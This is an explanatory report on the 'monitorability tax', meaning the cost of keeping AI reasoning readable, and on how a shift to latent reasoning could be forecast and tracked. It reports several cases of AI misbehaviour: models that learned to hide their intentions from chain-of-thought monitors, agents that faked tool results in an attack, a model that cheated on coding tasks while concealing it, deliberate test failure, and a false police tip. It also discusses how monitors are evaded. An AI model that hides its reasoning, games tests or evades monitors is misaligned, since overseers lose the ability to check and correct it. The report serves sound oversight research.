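Researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up to keep reasoning readable. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's March 2025 paper, uses it in discussing training against a chain-of-thought monitor. A little of this training made models more capable and better behaved, but too much taught them to hide their intentions. The tax was the improvement a developer gave up by not applying this training to the chain of thought.

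OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a "tax" on choosing a smaller model that is easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of 100, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. However, the small model needed more computation per answer to match the larger one, and with the same computation it did slightly worse. OpenAI trained each model only once and didn't count the extra time a customer would wait, so the size of this tax is uncertain.

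When a developer chooses an architecture, the tax is any savings or performance they give up by keeping a design that has to reason in text.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing and could save 10% of that, or $100 million, by switching to latent reasoning. It would lose CoT monitoring and need a replacement, such as activation monitors, closer inspection of actions and tighter limits on what the model may do. If the replacement cost $150 million a year, the developer would lose $50 million a year by switching. With no competitors, it would therefore keep readable reasoning unless switching saved more than 15% of its computing budget.

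Now add a rival of the same size with the same choice. If only one company switches, it cuts its prices and gains $40 million in profit from new customers, while the other loses $120 million. (The loss is bigger than the gain because the price cut hands some of the money to customers.) Compared with both companies keeping readable reasoning, the developer's yearly result is:

| | Rival keeps readable reasoning | Rival switches |
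|---|---|---|
| Developer keeps readable reasoning | 0 | −$120 million |
| Developer switches | −$10 million | −$50 million |

The developer does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. Two companies that trust each other will both keep readable reasoning, but without that trust both will switch, and each will end up $50 million worse off. A false belief about a rival is enough to cause this, which is why Pachocki worried that confused reporting about Astra could start a race.

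The outcome also depends on the size of the saving. With the other figures unchanged:

| Saving on computing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Neither company switches, even if the other does |
| 3% to 11% | Each company does what it expects the other to do |
| 11% to 15% | Both switch, although both end up worse off |
| Above 15% | A company would switch even without a rival |

*SMELT* reports savings of 7% to 18% from looping, which would fall across the last three rows. The 50% to 90% savings that Kahn cites would make switching an easy decision. But a developer that adopted only a few loops would have less monitoring to replace, so its costs would also be lower.

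The $150 million covers only what the company would pay. If a model that nobody could monitor caused a disaster, much of the damage would fall on other people. Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that readable reasoning benefits the public as well as the developer, and that companies will therefore sacrifice too much of it by default.

### Reasons to switch

Cost is the most obvious reason developers might choose a design whose reasoning is harder to read. Kahn reports that many businesses are complaining about the price of the most advanced models, so a cheaper design could win customers quickly.

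Rumours about competitors add to the pressure. Forkast cites reports from The Information suggesting that Anthropic and Google DeepMind are exploring similar opaque designs. The claim is second-hand and concerns research, not released models, but in the middle rows of the example, even an unconfirmed report could change what a company does.

Kahn adds that hidden reasoning is harder to distil, meaning to copy by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. American companies have accused Chinese ones of copying their models' reasoning this way. But a developer can get most of this protection by not showing customers the CoT. OpenAI has hidden its models' CoT since o1-preview. Pachocki says the main reason was to protect the CoT from pressure to look good, and that preventing distillation was secondary.

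Some efficiency techniques may interfere with monitoring less than they seem to. Kahn describes one called Prefix Sliding, in which the model keeps the prompt and its last several thousand reasoning tokens but discards many of those in between. Kahn counts it among the methods that can destroy part of the chain of thought, but the model still writes the tokens before discarding them, so a developer could save a copy for the monitor.

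### Reasons to keep readable reasoning

Developers use the CoT to evaluate their models as well as to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues note that it can show when a model has memorised a test's answers, failed because of a bug in the test software, or realised that it was being tested. A company that lost this information would find its models harder to evaluate and improve.

Readable reasoning also helps after something goes wrong, as it did with the attack on Hugging Face. The agents in that attack had faked the results of some of their tool calls. Greenblatt, who helped investigate, argues that with extensive latent reasoning, the agents could have invented a consistent false account of events without planning it anywhere an investigator could read.

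OpenAI already monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". This shows that the company is willing to devote compute to monitoring, but not how much performance it would give up to keep reasoning readable.

Customer trust gives developers less reason to keep reasoning readable than it first seems. Mowshowitz asks who would use a system that had become unreliable because nobody could monitor it, and points out that ordinary people can understand a CoT far more easily than a chart of activations. But OpenAI's customers don't see the raw CoT, so they might not notice its loss until something failed.

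People connected with OpenAI disagree about whether developers should give up a stronger design to keep reasoning readable. Joshua Achiam argues that readable reasoning was always too fragile to be the basis of long-term safety, and that developers shouldn't treat it as a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that developers shouldn't break a method that is still useful and has no replacement just because it may eventually fail. Achiam's argument is a good reason to invest in other methods, but it would justify switching now only if one of them already worked about as well.

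### What developers have promised

The 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They recommended that developers create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and use them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version.

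The paper's recommendations on architecture are weak. It says a developer "might consider" whether to go ahead with a design that lacks a monitorable CoT, and should then explain its decision in the system card if it releases the model. It also accepts that a small loss of monitorability could be worthwhile if it greatly improved alignment, and warns that firm commitments to protect the CoT could get in the way of better safety methods. The paper gives its authors' personal views and doesn't bind their employers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports about Astra were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines, but this paper didn't set such a line.

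The Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 brief is more direct about architecture. It recommends designs that depend on written reasoning, and gives the example of a developer rejecting a change that would make a model slightly more capable but much less legible. It doesn't cover the difficult case, in which the change would make the model much more capable, and it allows other considerations to override its recommendations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all belong to the Forum, so they share at least this position.

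OpenAI was firmer in Astra's system card, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but it didn't specify the limit. Mowshowitz calls the statement vague and wants OpenAI to name a figure. Korbak, while still at OpenAI, said that the company believed a certain level of monitorability was necessary and that it would soon explain its thinking.

The statement also has an exception for "new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", meaning evidence that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It refers to monitoring in general, so OpenAI could keep its word while replacing CoT monitoring with another kind. draganover reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing a move beyond CoT monitoring.

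In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki calls CoT monitoring OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment works. He writes that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit the pace of AI progress. This promise covers the speed of development, not which architectures OpenAI will use. Pachocki also sees the need for powerful AI to defend people against other AI as a strong argument for continuing quickly. A company that accepted that argument might find it hard to give up a stronger design.

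Several researchers want AI companies to make a joint commitment. Korbak would like the leading companies to agree never to train a frontier-scale language model that is recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable. Jasmine Wang, a co-author of the 2025 paper, proposed a commitment or standard across laboratories to avoid neuralese. Micah Carroll of OpenAI argues that it is in everyone's interest to agree on shared bounds for monitorability. In the worked example, a believable promise would be enough when the saving is between 3% and 11%, because neither company wants to switch first. At 13%, switching first would bring a profit of $20 million, so the agreement would need a larger penalty.

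### Disclosure rules and proposed restrictions

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document each model's architecture and number of parameters, and to give the documentation to the EU's AI Office if it asks. Developers can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code also covers the monitorability reports that The Next Web describes. European officials may therefore be able to learn whether a model loops even if the public can't.

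These rules make a developer describe its design but don't stop it from choosing a latent one. They also do little to build trust between companies if rivals can't read each other's filings. The Stack suggests that the AI Act's logging duties could also cause difficulty for models like Astra. But those duties cover recording events in high-risk systems, and a log of what the system did might satisfy them without readable reasoning.

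Pachocki wants to go further and have governments turn the companies' own safety policies into mandatory standards for continued development, enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Dean Ball has also called for legislation that would let independent experts examine architectural decisions and report to the government and the public. Both proposals could make latent reasoning harder to adopt by requiring a developer to prove that it can oversee the model in some other way, though neither would ban it.

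In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) make a legal case for readable AI. They argue that unmonitorable systems undermine accountability and that capabilities shouldn't advance at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise the systems. Their examples include the attack on Hugging Face and a false tip that Anthropic's agents sent to a police department.

### Training models to be monitorable

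Developers would have less reason to switch if readable reasoning cost less. Bakker and Anwar tested a way to achieve this with an extra stage of training that rewards a CoT for being informative about the answer that follows it. The model writes several chains of thought and answers for the same question. Each pair then earns

reward = (1 / L) × log(p_own / p_average)

Here L is the length of the answer in tokens, p_own is the probability of that answer after its own CoT, and p_average is its average probability after all the CoTs written for that question. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after three others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading its CoT wouldn't help predict it.

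A model could cheat by giving ordinary words private meanings. To discourage this, the training penalises the model for changing which answers tend to follow a given CoT. The training uses no monitor, so the model has no particular one to learn to evade.

Bakker and Anwar first trained an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to shorten its reasoning. This saved tokens but lowered its monitorability, which another model scored from 0 to 4 by how complete and legible the reasoning was. On a set of hard science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. The extra training then recovered part of the loss:

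| Test | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| Hard science questions | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| Broad academic knowledge | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| Competition maths | 23.6% | 72.5% |

If the shorter reasoning had saved a company $100 million, the company could recover more than half of the monitorability lost on the science questions for about $20 million. The result is less encouraging for maths, where recovering 23.6% of the lost monitorability used up 27.5% of the savings. Undoing some of the shortening might have worked as well. Maths also needs long reasoning more than the other two tests do, so it is the closest of the three to the tasks that matter for a safety case.

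In a harder test, they started with a small model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks while hiding this from a monitor. The extra training raised the share of cheating that a monitor caught from 1.4% to 37.4%, with few additional false alarms. Rewarding the model just for writing more raised that share to only 3.9%. The training made the reasoning more revealing, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

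Other studies suggest that the tax can be reduced. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three training methods and found that they generally improved monitorability, though by different amounts, and its two scoring methods sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two fixes for accidental pressure on the CoT that improved both monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training, so a developer who used them would face no tax for that part of the problem. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions and reading its new reasoning also helped, and this adds work only when someone wants a closer look.

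All of these methods require a model that still writes its reasoning in words. They reduce how much developers give up to keep reasoning readable, which could stop some from switching to a stronger design, but they don't make the text necessary.

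## How can a change of paradigm be forecast and tracked?

A developer that relies on reading its models' reasoning needs warning before this stops working, because another safety method would take time to build. Forecasts could give years of warning, but the existing ones are based on very little evidence. Measurements of new models give less warning, but other people can check them.

### Schulz's prediction markets

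Schulz set up a group of prediction markets on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. A price of 54% means that the traders, taken together, put the chance of the event at about 54%. Four of the markets ask by what date each of these things will be true:

- at least one leading system is not a reasoning model;
- no leading system is a reasoning model;
- at least one leading reasoning model uses neuralese;
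- all leading reasoning models use neuralese.

In these markets, a leading or state-of-the-art (SOTA) system must be widely regarded as one of the three to five best and do very well on major benchmarks. It must also be in real use by the public or inside an AI company, so a prototype that a company is only testing doesn't count. Each market has nine dates, six months apart, from 1 January 2026 to 1 January 2030.

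Very few people have traded on these markets. In mid-December 2025, Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* had seven traders, and its *By what date will all SOTA reasoning models use neuralese?* had two. In February 2026, Manifold's market on when no leading system will be a reasoning model also had two traders.

| Event | Date of price | By January 2027 | By January 2028 | By January 2030 |
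|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leading system is a reasoning model | February 2026 | 17% | 34% | 59% |
| At least one leading reasoning model uses neuralese | December 2025 | 38% | 54% | 87% |
| All leading reasoning models use neuralese | December 2025 | 34% | 55% | 69% |

The two neuralese prices for January 2028 are inconsistent. If all leading models use neuralese, then at least one does, so "all" can't be more likely than "at least one". But "all" was priced at 55% and "at least one" at 54%. A trader could have bet on "at least one" for 54 and against "all" for 45, paying 99 in total for a guaranteed return of at least 100. The gap was wider in October 2025, when Manifold had "all" at 59%, from a single trader, and "at least one" at 52%. The same bets would then have cost 93.

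The prices on reasoning models have a similar problem. In December 2025, the six traders on Manifold's *SOTA AI at EOY 2026 a reasoning model?* gave a 94% chance that at least one leading system would be a reasoning model at the end of 2026, which leaves 6% for none. Two months later, the price for none on 1 January 2027, one day after that deadline, was 17%. The end-of-year market should have the higher figure for none, because its definition of a reasoning model is stricter and requires the extra computation to produce something people can read or translate.

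The markets' 34% chance that no leading system will be a reasoning model by January 2028 looks far too high. Coconut counts as a reasoning model in these markets, so a switch to latent reasoning wouldn't qualify as a change. Every leading company would have to stop using extra computation before answering, even though models that use it have set every record on Epoch's index since September 2024. The markets' definitions are more useful than their prices because the definitions state in advance what would count as a change.

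### Other forecasts

Another Manifold market, on when the best language model will reason in latent space, has attracted more traders. In April 2026, 16 traders put the chance at 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028 and 65% by January 2029, the same as in March. This market's test is much looser than Schulz's, because a model qualifies if it runs an internal vector through the same weights again at least once before producing a token.

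Manifold's market *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* concerns the end of 2030. Its price fell from 86% in November 2025 to 70% in February 2026, while the number of traders rose from 20 to 22. The market's creator would probably resolve it as "yes" whenever people can't follow the model's thinking, even if the model still reasons in text. One of Schulz's other markets covers the narrower possibility that a leading model will reason in ordinary language but with concepts that human experts can't follow. In May 2026, two traders on Manifold gave that a 26% chance by January 2028.

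Forecasters on Metaculus submit probabilities instead of placing bets. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) had 13 forecasters and a median forecast of 19 June 2027. They gave a 25% chance of a public release before 18 September 2026 and a 10% chance of one after the start of 2030.

In *AI 2027*, the leading company adopts neuralese in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published. According to the scenario, as quoted in *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures*, companies hadn't adopted it earlier because the performance gain was probably too small. In early 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 23 months become 23 / 0.65 ≈ 35 months, which moves adoption to March 2028. This adjustment is crude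 because adopting neuralese depends on particular research results and on one company's willingness to use them.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts the opposite, that language models will still use a text chain of thought in 2027. It also predicts wide agreement that language models are reaching a plateau. The record Epoch score in November 2026 counts against the plateau prediction, but the chain-of-thought prediction could still be right for other reasons.

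### What Astra means for these forecasts

All the market and Metaculus figures above date from before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Whether Astra fulfils a forecast depends on the wording:

| Forecast | Would Astra count? |
|---|---|
| Schulz's market on at least one model using neuralese | Only if its design allows any number of loops |
| Manifold's latent-space market | Probably, if it loops and the market's creator considers it the best model |
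| Manifold's market on thinking in neuralese by 2030 | Probably not, because people can follow its reasoning |
| Metaculus' question on neuralese recurrence | Only if a few loops count as recurrence |
| *AI 2027* | No, because researchers in the scenario struggle to read the model's thoughts |

Astra came out 15 days before the date by which Metaculus forecasters had expected a 25% chance of a release, so if it counted, it would have been early but not astonishing. When Larsen said that events had overtaken *AI 2027*, Pachocki had not yet described Astra's limited depth. The scenario's own date is still three months away.

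The latent-space market is the easiest of these for Astra to satisfy. The market's creator judges which model is best mainly from tests of reasoning such as FrontierMath, where Astra did extremely well, and all later dates resolve as "yes" once one leading model qualifies. But two loops would be enough to qualify, so a "yes" would be very weak evidence of whether chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring still works.

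### A base-rate estimate

A simpler way to forecast is to start from how long reasoning models have already led. Suppose their lead will last L months in total, and today is a random moment within it. If T months have passed, the fraction T / L is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The lead will last at least t more months if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T / L is no more than T / (T + t). So

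chance of lasting at least t more months = T / (T + t)

From o1's release in September 2024 to December 2026, T is 27 months. Transformers have led for longer, about 114 months if we count from mid-2017:

| Further time needed | Reasoning models (T = 27) | Transformers (T = 114) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 69% | 90% |
| 2 years | 53% | 83% |
| 3 years | 43% | 76% |
| 5 years | 31% | 66% |
| 10 years | 18% | 49% |

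The rule assumes that we know only how long the lead has lasted and that today is not a special time. Neither is quite true. Many people are asking this question now because of Astra, and a question prompted by signs of change is more likely to come near the end of a paradigm. But developers have built their training methods and products around text, which should slow a change.

The rule can also fail suddenly. By August 2024, chatbots without extended reasoning had led for the 21 months since ChatGPT's release, so the rule would have put their chance of leading for another year at 64%. OpenAI released o1 the next month. This shows that the rule is little help in forecasting a change that a company is already preparing, although one miss doesn't discredit a 64% forecast.

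Counting in months may also be misleading if AI research is speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025. If each month since then counts as two, reasoning models have led for 13 + 28 = 41 months' worth of progress, and the next year will add another 24. Their chance of staying dominant for another year then falls from 69% to 41 / 65 = 63%, and for another two years from 53% to 46%.

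The length of the period matters more than this adjustment. The estimated chance that reasoning models stay dominant is 69% if developers need CoT monitoring for one year, but 18% if they need it for ten. Nobody knows how long they will need it. If one, three and ten years are equally likely, the average chance is 43%.

Using the transformer's record raises the average to 72%, but that figure is too reassuring for a safety case, because a transformer that loops hundreds of times is still a transformer and may not need to write its reasoning down. The figures for reasoning models have a similar weakness, since reasoning models could stay dominant even if they came to reason entirely in activations.

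### Four signals to track

Because these estimates are rough, developers and regulators need a way to notice a change as it happens. Four measurements would cover most of the ways CoT monitoring could stop being viable. The thresholds in the last column are suggestions, not an existing standard.

| Signal | Who can measure it | How often | When to make a new safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capability records held by reasoning models | Anyone, from public results | At every major release | A model without extended reasoning takes the overall record, and a second index confirms it |
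| Serial depth between readable tokens | The developer, or anyone if the design is public | Before training, and before any change to how the model runs | Depth is twice that in the current safety case, or grows with the length of the answer |
| No-CoT time horizon | The developer, or evaluators who can switch reasoning off | For every major model, and during training | The horizon is within three doublings of the shortest dangerous task |
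| Score on open monitorability tests | The developer, or evaluators who can read the CoT | For every major model, with an outside review every six months | The monitor catches less than the safety case assumes |

The share of records set by reasoning models is the easiest indicator to track, and it is still 100% on Epoch's index. A false alarm could come from a quick model that wins a single benchmark, a recalculation that reverses the order of two close scores, or a model sold as non-reasoning that writes out its working in the answer.

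The share would stay at 100% after a switch to latent reasoning, so testing each leading model with its reasoning on and off would also help. A shrinking gap between the two scores would suggest that written reasoning was becoming less necessary, even if reasoning models still scored highest.

### Measuring depth between readable tokens

Measuring opaque serial depth would reveal a change of design that the records miss. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which steps in a computation count as interpretable, and this choice can change the result greatly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives two depths for the same model. If people can interpret what passes between its rounds of revision, its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they can't, the depth is roughly 48 times as great, because the calculation allows for 48 rounds.

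Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule that settles such cases before training starts. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- The model originally learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- Its possible outputs are still the tokens the model learned in that way.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it treats those tokens as another kind of data.

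The longest chain of computation without a readable step is the "NLS depth", short for natural-language-rooted node-separated depth. The basic unit is any operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one. For an ordinary transformer, the depth is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the length of the internal vector, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model with 100 layers, a vector of 8,192 numbers and a text of about a million tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900. Doubling the length of the vector adds only 400. Running all the layers twice raises the depth to 17,800, and taking 1,000 Coconut steps raises it to 8.9 million.

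According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text is deeper than 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. They consider doubling depth through looping equivalent to years of ordinary scaling, so it makes sense to repeat the safety tests when depth doubles. By that standard, Astra may already have needed a new safety case, because Sheffield and colleagues infer from Pachocki's public statement that it could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models.

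Depth figures are comparable only if people calculate them the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the limit for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model they examined, at 4,490. With the more flexible operations that Sheffield and colleagues allow, the same model has a total depth of 1,922, with 73 for each of its 22 layers of short-range attention and 79 for each of its four layers of full attention. A developer could therefore appear to have halved a model's depth just by changing the method of calculation.

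Some high depth readings are false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is unusually deep for its number of layers, but Sheffield and colleagues blame a flaw in their definition, which gives full weight to long chains of tiny calculations. They are more worried by Kimi-K3, whose design allows somewhat more hidden computation. A design called Mamba is only moderately deeper than a transformer, even though it carries a hidden state from token to token, because an equivalent calculation can produce its output in parallel.

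The measure also misses some real problems. Reinforcement learning can make a CoT unreadable without changing the depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation so that developers can calculate the depth before they spend money on training. The measure also does not detect when groups of models that already reason in activations switch from sending each other text to sending activations.

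### Measuring silent ability

A model can also learn to do more with the same depth, so the no-CoT time horizon is a necessary second check. The suggested margin is three doublings because Astra's horizon in AISI's maths tests was about three doublings above its predecessor's. A developer with a smaller margin could lose all of it in one generation. If the shortest dangerous task would take a person eight hours, the developer should make a new safety case once the horizon reaches one hour. The wider estimate for Astra already extends to one hour.

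A false alarm might come from leaked test questions or a better prompt. Evaluators can guard against this by using new private questions and running older models with the same prompt. Deciding how much to train a model for the test is harder. Sheffield and colleagues point out that too little training may leave an ability hidden, while too much may teach the model something it couldn't do before.

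Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a way to tell whether a new design is especially good at hidden reasoning. A company would calculate two scores on Epoch's index, one with chain of thought and one without, and compare their growth with the historical pattern. For example, if a 10-point rise in the first score has usually come with a 6-point rise in the second, and a new design raises both by 10, then the second has risen 4 points more than general progress would explain.

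A comparison like this would have helped in the dispute over how much of Astra's silent ability was due to general intelligence. For the safety case, though, the cause is less important than the ability, because a model that can complete a dangerous task without writing anything down is a problem even if that ability is exactly on trend.

### OpenAI's open monitorability tests

Monitorability tests check whether a monitor detects what a model does, while the other three signals concern what a model can do. With *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026), OpenAI released most of its tests for other developers to use, keeping back those that depend on private or restricted data. It promised to publish results in its system cards for as long as CoT monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy, and added results to the cards of models going back to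 o3. Outsiders can therefore follow the results over time.

The tests use the score described earlier, which OpenAI calls g-mean². It multiplies the share of real cases caught by the share of other cases correctly cleared. Monitors with very different risks can get the same score. One that catches 95% of real cases and clears 84% of the others scores about 0.80, as does one that catches 81% and clears 99%, but the second misses nearly four times as many real cases. A safety case should therefore set a minimum for the share of real cases caught, as well as a limit on false alarms.

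OpenAI has already had a false alarm of its own. In the tests where a monitor has to notice the influence of a hint or other addition, researchers run each problem 30 times with the addition and 30 times without it, then calculate

effect = share of runs showing the behaviour with the addition − share without it

If the addition does nothing, about half of the problems will still show a positive effect by chance, and the monitor will lose marks for missing an influence that wasn't there. During one training run, the model had mostly stopped failing deliberately, so the test of deliberate failure was measuring noise when its score seemed to fall.

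Guan and colleagues fixed this by using 18 of the 30 runs in each group to decide whether a problem shows a clear effect, and the other 12 to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both would tend to select problems with lucky results. After the change, fewer than 10% of the problems qualified from about step 600 of training onward, too few for OpenAI to report a score. A fall in the score is therefore hard to interpret without first knowing how many valid cases are behind it.

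Open tests could also miss a real decline, because models may see the questions in training and learn what a good result looks like. Redwood Research recommends adding stress tests in which evaluators help the model evade the monitor, first with a simple prompt, then with an optimised one, and finally with training. It also recommends checking real cases of misbehaviour for steps the model left out of its CoT. Outside experts should receive the unredacted results about every six months and be able to run their own experiments.

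METR could do some of this work. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), it set out to measure how well AI monitors detect sabotage and to learn what makes a system easier or harder to monitor. Outside evaluators would need access to the raw chain of thought, which OpenAI hides from its customers.

Even good monitorability tests can't replace information about a model's design. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that people who rely on such tests alone will overestimate safety, and suggests that companies make commitments about both monitorability and architecture. A model might pass the tests because it still tends to think out loud, even though its design no longer requires it to. Measuring the model's depth would show that it could stop thinking out loud.

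### The gap left by secret designs

Depth is the only one of the four signals that can give a warning before a company trains a model. It is also the one that outsiders can't measure for the leading closed models. Pachocki said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but this helped less than it might have because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies give depth as a multiple of an open model's. If OpenAI reported that Astra was 1.5 times as deep as Qwen3-235B, anyone could work out Astra's approximate depth.

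Companies could make such figures credible without publishing their designs. Redwood Research suggests that an independent evaluator could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements. The evaluator would cover every general-purpose model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier. It would publish the greatest depth in regular use and the depth of the models the company uses most. These figures would reach the public and rival companies, unlike the documents developers may have to give the EU's AI Office.

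A low reported depth could still be misleading if a company can raise the depth at will. A developer might train a looped model to work with 32 loops, release it with two, and increase the number when a competitor caught up. Sheffield and colleagues therefore see value in reporting the greatest depth at which a model works well, alongside the depth at which people use it.

Until companies provide verified figures, outsiders have to infer a model's depth from what it can do without writing out its reasoning, and the dispute over Astra shows how uncertain such inferences are. A regulator who doesn't know a model's depth shouldn't accept a safety case that assumes it is low. The claim that the model is harmless without its CoT would then have to be based on tests of dangerous abilities, with a wider margin for error.

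The earliest warning might come from how companies allocate their research resources. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and how many of their researchers they devote to designs that could allow much more latent reasoning. OpenAI had its first convincing results with reasoning models in mid-2023, more than a year before it released o1. From similar figures at that time, outsiders could have learned that the last change of paradigm was coming while the public record still showed only chatbots.
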